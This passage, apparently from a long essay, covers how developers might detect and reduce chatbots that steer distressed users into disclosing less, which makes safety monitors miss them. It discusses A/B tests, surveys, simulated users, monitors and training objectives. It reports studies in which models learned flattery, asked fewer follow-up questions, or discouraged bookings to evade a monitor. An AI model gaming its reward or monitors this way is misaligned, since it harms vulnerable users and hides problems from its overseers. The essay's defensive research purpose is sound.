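| OpenAI's April 2025 update | More flattery and validation | Preferred it in tests, though many complained after release | A comparison that isolates the ratings, and any distress monitor |
| Cursor's Composer | Better edits, and for a time too many questions | Sent fewer dissatisfied messages | Evidence that the model discouraged complaints |
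| Anthropic's rated conversations | Nothing, since the study did not train a model | Gave disempowering conversations higher ratings | Training on the ratings |

Meta ranks first because its experiment had real users, random assignment and three different weights on the reward, and because the trained versions asked fewer of the questions that might have led a troubled user to say more. Cursor ranks fourth because its users probably had less to complain about, though it could arguably rank higher because it is the only case in which a company reported a change in what real users wrote.

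## How can developers detect steering and make it less likely?

To check whether distressed users have become harder to find, a company could start with the A/B tests it probably already runs, which show how a new version of a chatbot changes users' messages. It needs evidence from outside the conversation to learn why the messages changed.

### What an A/B test can show

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so if the monitor flags fewer users of the new version, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, the new version must be the cause. Comparing this month's flags with last month's cannot show that the new version caused a drop, because a holiday, a news story or many new customers could also have changed the total.

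However, the test does not show whether the new version relieved distress or only led users to write less about it. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the new version can then change both how users feel and what they write.

The test also needs many users, because distress is rare. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

users per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

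With the constant 7.85, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the versions do not differ, and an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference if the rates really are p₁ and p₂. Both percentages are conventional choices. The table starts from OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| Change to detect | Users needed per version |
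|---|---|
| Rate falls from 0.15% to 0.135% | 993,000 |
| The same fall, seen through a monitor that misses 10% of these users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else | 1,960,000 |
| Rate falls from 0.15% to 0.075% | 31,000 |
| Among users whose first message suggests distress, the share who go on to describe it falls from 60% to 54% | 1,065 |

A million users is roughly a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly total, but many companies have fewer than that and could detect only drastic changes this way.

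Comparing only users whose first message suggests distress greatly reduces the number of users needed for the comparison. The comparison is fair because users write the first message of their first conversation before either version has replied. The company still needs just as much traffic, because if one user in a thousand opens that way, finding 1,065 of them takes about a million users per version. But the resulting group is small enough to survey or interview. It leaves out people who would mention their distress only if the chatbot asked, and a less inquisitive version would affect those people most.

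OpenAI supplements real-world measurements with pre-release tests on conversations it selects for difficulty, because the relevant conversations are so rare in real use. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version, according to automated grading. These tests need far fewer conversations, but they grade the chatbot's replies, not what users write next.

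Consent is also a problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, argues that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. Asking for consent protects users, but those who volunteer may be unusually willing to talk about their feelings. Once a company has good reason to think that one version of its chatbot keeps people from asking for help, it is hard to justify giving that version to anyone.

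### Telling relief from silence

To distinguish the two explanations, the company can compare flags with a measure of well-being that it collects outside the chat.

| Flags under the new version | Well-being outside the chat | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Improves | The new version helps |
| Fall | Stays the same or gets worse | Users write less about their distress |
| Rise | Stays the same or improves | Users write more openly |
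| Rise | Gets worse | The new version does harm |

Real results may be mixed, since a version can help some people and silence others. Concluding that something "stays the same" also requires a survey large enough to rule out a difference that matters, because a small survey can miss a real change.

Phang and colleagues' trial had all the necessary parts. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three forms of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for one of three kinds of daily task over 28 days. Participants answered standard questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers also ran automated classifiers on the conversations, applying twelve of them only to users' messages and six only to the chatbot's.

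Scoring users' messages separately from the chatbot's proved useful. The chatbot's engaging voice showed more signs of emotion than its neutral one, but the classifiers for users' messages did not show the same pattern. A monitor that scored whole conversations could have counted the chatbot's warmth as the user's.

Conversation length can also distort a comparison. The classifiers marked a conversation as positive if any message in it was positive, and Phang and colleagues point out that this makes long conversations more likely to be marked positive. A chatbot that ended conversations sooner would therefore get fewer flags, even if users wrote the same messages up to that point. Comparing only each user's first few messages would remove this distortion, but it would also discard whatever people reveal later.

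Such trials lose many participants. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished, although the researchers paid $100 for completing the study. If the people who became most unhappy were also the most likely to leave, the final questionnaires would make every version look better than it was. Shorter surveys may reduce dropout. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of chatbot users, asked one question about each of six aspects of well-being, and the answers were consistent enough to combine into a single score.

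The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In their fuller report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that loneliness fell slightly across the study, but that the holidays or the season could have been the cause. A company doesn't need such a group to compare two versions, because the season affects both, but it does need one to claim that either version is good for people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a group without a chatbot in a three-week experiment with 1,400 adults, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some AI users to stop using AI.

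#### Whom to survey, and when

A general survey of users would almost certainly miss the problem. Suppose a new version lowered every distressed user's score on a well-being scale by a full standard deviation, an enormous effect. Distressed users are 0.15% of all users, so the overall average would fall by only 0.0015 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 7 million completed surveys per version. Among users whose first message suggested distress, about 390 surveys per version would be enough to detect a change of a fifth of a standard deviation. Real effects may be smaller than that. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students, reported statistically significant benefits for loneliness and belonging, but the standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04.

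Surveying only the users whom the monitor flagged would be a mistake, because the old and new versions' flagged groups could differ before the survey began. If the new version silences the more reserved half of distressed users, its flagged group contains mainly talkative people, while the old version's contains both kinds.

The survey could ask directly, for instance, "Was there anything you wanted to bring up but didn't?" If answers differed between versions, that would be fairly direct evidence of steering, at least among people who remember what they left out. But someone the chatbot had persuaded that her sleeplessness was normal might truthfully answer no.

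The timing of measurements matters because an early improvement may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with ones that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and long-term well-being did not improve. A company that measured only mood during the first few chats would have preferred the relationship-seeking chatbots.

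Later outcomes are harder to collect but more informative. In the sycophancy experiment, researchers asked people what they had done with the chatbot's advice and how much time they spent with others. In the deactivation experiment, researchers sent eleven daily surveys and followed up two weeks after the last one. For the woman who lost her job, it would be useful to know whether she told her husband, saw a doctor or dealt with her debts. To ask her, the company would have to keep her contact details and link her answers to her conversations, which is a serious intrusion for someone who chose a chatbot because she did not want to burden anyone. The company would also need staff ready to respond if she said she was in danger.

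People may write differently when they know they are being watched. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) therefore waited until the end to ask participants to share their chat logs. A company could do the same, but some people would refuse, perhaps because of what they had written.

#### Clues in the conversations

Opening messages become useful again after people have used a version for some weeks. The chatbot has not yet replied when a user writes an opening message, so any difference between the groups' opening messages must come from earlier conversations. If users of the new version now rarely open with a problem, either they have fewer problems or they have stopped expecting help. The outside survey can help show which.

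Switching people between versions would show how quickly the influence acts. Gower-Winter and colleagues use a similar idea to test whether a classifier's predictions change the data it later receives. They temporarily replace the predictions with an arbitrary pattern of labels, swap the labels after a fixed period, and check whether the data change in response. In simulations without any such influence, the method raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time. Longer periods made real influence easier to detect.

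It would be indefensible to apply the method directly to a distress monitor, because that would mean withholding crisis banners from some suicidal users. A company could instead alternate users between two versions of the chatbot that it already considers safe. If users write more openly as soon as they switch versions, the influence probably acts within each conversation. If their openness takes weeks to recover, the earlier version has probably changed what they expect.

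The company can also count how often the chatbot asks open questions, asks leading questions, changes the subject, or says goodbye soon after the user has mentioned something painful, since these acts can invite disclosure or close it off. The counts take little effort and need no judgement about how the user feels. They work best for specific acts. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to distress and delusion, trained annotators agreed well on whether a reply directed the user to outside support (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on how far a reply encouraged the user to elaborate (0.39).

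A drop in open questions is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that users revealed less. To test this, the company could use one version of the chatbot for everyone and randomly add an open question to some of its replies. If the question makes users mention distress more often, without making them feel worse afterwards, the monitors were probably missing some distressed users when the chatbot didn't ask it.

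### A test with users whose distress is known

Surveys can only estimate how people feel. With simulated users, a developer can set each user's emotional state in advance and measure how much of it shows in the user's messages. The following proposed test combines techniques that researchers have tried separately.

The developer first writes descriptions of several hundred fictional people, some well and some in different degrees of distress. Each description covers the person's circumstances and feelings, and the chatbot never sees it. A language model then plays each person in conversation with the old version of the chatbot and the new one. The developer instructs it to keep the person's feelings fixed but let the chatbot's replies affect what she chooses to mention. Finally, the monitor reads the conversations. If it flags 80% of the people in danger when they talk with the old version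 and 70% when they talk with the new one, the new version has lowered recall by ten percentage points. About 290 conversations per version would be enough to detect that difference, although repeated conversations with the same fictional person would count for less.

The developer can count how many distressed simulated users the monitor missed. With real users it would have to guess, as in the worked example of the company with a million users. The developer also won't mistake a cheerful goodbye for successful care when the simulated person feels no better.

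Aquilina and colleagues show that part of this is feasible. They created 30 fictional people from features of 40 real cases and had a language model play them over 16 turns, as they went from no distress to mild distress, moderate distress and then thoughts of harm. Two raters with clinical training judged the distress in a sample of the messages, and their ratings closely matched the intended levels (0.81 on a similar scale of agreement).

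Their instructions set how much distress the simulated user expressed, so that every chatbot received comparable messages. The proposed test needs that expression to vary with the chatbot's replies, so it would no longer be right to check that the user's messages closely match her state. Instead, the developer could first have an interviewer ask each simulated person open questions, and confirm that clinicians can identify her state from the answers. Any loss of information in later conversations would then come from how the chatbot conducted them.

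The largest uncertainty is whether simulated people fall silent for the same reasons as real ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real chatbot users. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, grouped similar descriptions, and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. For coding conversations, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. For writing tasks, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411, and the closest simulator had been trained on data that overlapped with the test data.

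Simulators were relatively good at reproducing what users ask for, what background they give, and whether they volunteer it or wait to be asked. They were worse at reproducing users' style and the kinds of conversational moves users make. Mehri and colleagues did not study distress, where the gap between simulated and real users could be wider. A test will miss steering if its simulated users describe their despair no matter how dismissive the reply, and will overestimate it if they fall silent too easily.

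Developers can reduce this risk by using several simulators, since Mehri and colleagues found that combining simulators with different strengths came closer to real behaviour. They can also check the simulators against a known human result. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, people told a chatbot far more about themselves when it asked, so developers should not rely on a simulator that fails to reproduce this effect to decide which version is safer. Even with a good simulator, the test would measure only whether distress remains visible. A version that really comforts people would not score better for it, because the simulated users cannot feel better during the test.

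### Monitoring the chatbot's messages

A monitor that reads the chatbot's messages does not depend on the user to reveal a problem. It could flag the chatbot for saying goodbye after a mention of suicide, even if the user replied only "thanks".

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested such a monitor as a way to protect users. The monitor appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window and barks when a separate classifier detects manipulation, such as flattery or bias towards a brand. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten points in 28 replies. One group had no protection. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two groups saw warnings during the chat, which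 one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing.

| Protection | Chatbot's manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged by the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and written exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

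Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced compliance. In one choice, 50% of people without protection picked the more expensive, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot favoured, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning. But people who saw the warning were no more likely to flag a manipulative message, and afterwards they did not report noticing more manipulation. People can therefore resist manipulation without reporting it. It also seems possible to report manipulation and still comply, since people flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings and memories more often than any other tactic but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

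Users often don't report steering. Participants could flag messages at any time, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged 4% of flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions. If the company had judged the chatbot by these flags, it would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong.

Smith and colleagues got a different result with their disclosure interface. People who used it were more resistant to the chatbot's influence and also rated its advice as more biased. This may be because the interface gave people more information, including a notice they could not skip. In early interviews, people ignored a detailed panel of warnings beside the chat but read short labels attached to individual messages.

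Developers need to find faulty replies before release more than they need to warn users. The Watchdog classifier's labels differed from the researchers' script on about a fifth of replies, usually because it flagged manipulation where the script called for none. That error rate is too high for acting on single replies, but tolerable for comparing two versions of a chatbot if it is the same for both. The classifier also had no category for anything like a premature goodbye, which is often innocent, so a monitor for steering would need its own categories and validation.

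A model can also learn to get favorable readings from a monitor of its own messages if those readings affect its training. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, filtering out false claims about bookings led the chatbot to discourage users from booking instead. But a model can evade this kind of monitor only by changing its own replies, which a developer can inspect, whereas steering shows up in what users leave out of their messages.

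### Keeping signals out of training and release decisions

The simplest way to keep training from selecting for steering of a signal is to make sure the model gains nothing from moving that signal. A company could train on experts' judgements and some user reactions, and use the distress monitor, complaints and outside surveys only to check the result. No company has published a comparison of models trained with and without holding signals back this way, so the case for doing so rests on incentive theory and the examples of training gone wrong.

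A company that ignores users' distress and complaints during training loses useful feedback and might produce a worse chatbot. A fall in distress is sometimes the best evidence that a reply helped, and complaints often identify real faults. The company can recover some of this feedback by having people study complaints and write better example replies. A person then decides what each complaint means before it affects the model, but this is slow and expensive.

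Reserved signals can also end up influencing the model if developers train it on users' thanks or if managers keep rejecting the version with more flags. Developers could address the second problem by using the monitor as an alarm instead of a score. An unexpected change in either direction would prompt an investigation with surveys and known-state tests, but would not by itself approve or block a release. Teams under pressure to launch would be tempted to treat a fall in flags as good news and skip the investigation.

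If a company does train on user reactions, it can limit their weight. This reduces the reward for steering but does not necessarily reduce steering in proportion. In Meta's experiment, even the smaller weight on hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. It may work better to limit the behaviour itself, by requiring a new version to ask distressed users open questions at least as often as the previous one. Cursor made a similar fix when it changed the reward that had taught its coding model to put off edits. If this fails, it will probably be because the model learns to add a stock question that satisfies the rule but invites no answer. The company would then have to update the rule. Users might also find the extra questions tiresome.

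### Objectives that exclude influence through the user

A more ambitious approach lets the model learn from users' reactions but does not reward it for changing the users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what that part should be like and deliberately acting on it can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

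Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person would stay on the path no matter what the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still adapts to changes it did not set out to cause.

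The same calculation would change the incentive in the earlier example, where a model scored points for calm messages and earned 12 with a rebuke but only 10 with a question. A path-specific objective would score the woman's second message after the rebuke as if she were still as willing to talk as after an ordinary reply. If that message then earned 5 points instead of 9, the rebuke would earn 8 in total, less than the question's 10.

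Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, treating readers' interests as delicate. Compared with ordinary training, recommendations were about as accurate and training time rose by less than 15%. Readers' interests drifted more slowly but still drifted, because even random recommendations change interests in this simulation. Removing an incentive protects people only if the system's unintended effects on them are harmless, and cheerful goodbyes that a chatbot copied from human writing would still do harm.

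The objective also requires an estimate of what the user would have written if the chatbot had not influenced her. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot identify such effects beyond a single step. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions, for example that users would have behaved as they do under a trusted default system. If that default is the previous version of the chatbot, and that version already made users quieter, the estimate will treat their quietness as normal.

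Distress adds another difficulty. If the developer treats the user's mood as delicate, the model gets no credit for comforting her, which is one of the chatbot's purposes. The developer would have to protect her willingness to talk while still rewarding an improvement in her mood. Both affect the score through the same messages, and nobody has shown how to separate the two effects in conversation. For now, the method is more practical for a narrower purpose, such as removing the reward for persuading users to expect less.

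### Penalising changes in what users want

A developer can predict how a system will influence its users and penalize that influence in training. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then score its recommendations against three sets of preferences: those users would have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The training objective adds the three scores, so a recommender gains little from changing users' preferences if they would have disliked its recommendations before the change.

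The experiment used simulated users whose preferences the researchers knew. The table shows the total scores for recommenders trained to maximise long-term reward.

| Recommendations judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender pushed users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy, and the result had no value to them, judged by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which many companies would be reluctant to accept. When the researchers estimated preferences from behaviour, as a real company would have to, they still ranked the systems correctly but overrated the one without the penalty, giving it 8.9 points in total instead of 6.3.

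Applied to a chatbot, this method would compare what long-term users ask for with what they asked for at the start, and with what similar users of a simpler chatbot ask for. A model that taught people to want only sympathy would be penalized. But so might a model that helped someone gain confidence and stop asking for reassurance, because the penalty applies to any change the designers haven't declared safe. The method also needs long records of personal conversations. People's wishes are much harder to infer from a chat than from a choice between articles, so the estimates could be poor where mistakes matter most.

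### Reporting without going through the chatbot

Users also need a way to report problems without talking to the chatbot. If the woman complains to the chatbot that it keeps changing the subject, it has another chance to do so. With a separate form, email address or phone line, she could make her complaint in her own words. The company should keep these reports out of the model's reward, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by discouraging people from making them.

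Reporting channels can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as users' emails to OpenAI's leaders did before the trouble with GPT-4o. They mainly require staff time, and reports about mental health need careful handling. Reports come from an unrepresentative minority, so their number is a poor measure of how common a problem is.

The flag button in the Watchdog experiment is the nearest evidence on how often people would use such a channel, and it is discouraging. People in a real crisis might have stronger reasons to report a bad reply than paid participants planning an imaginary trip, but they would also have less energy to do it. A company can partly compensate by having staff contact a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Those who left after an unhelpful conversation appear in neither the monitor's readings nor the complaints, and may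 never have been asked what happened.
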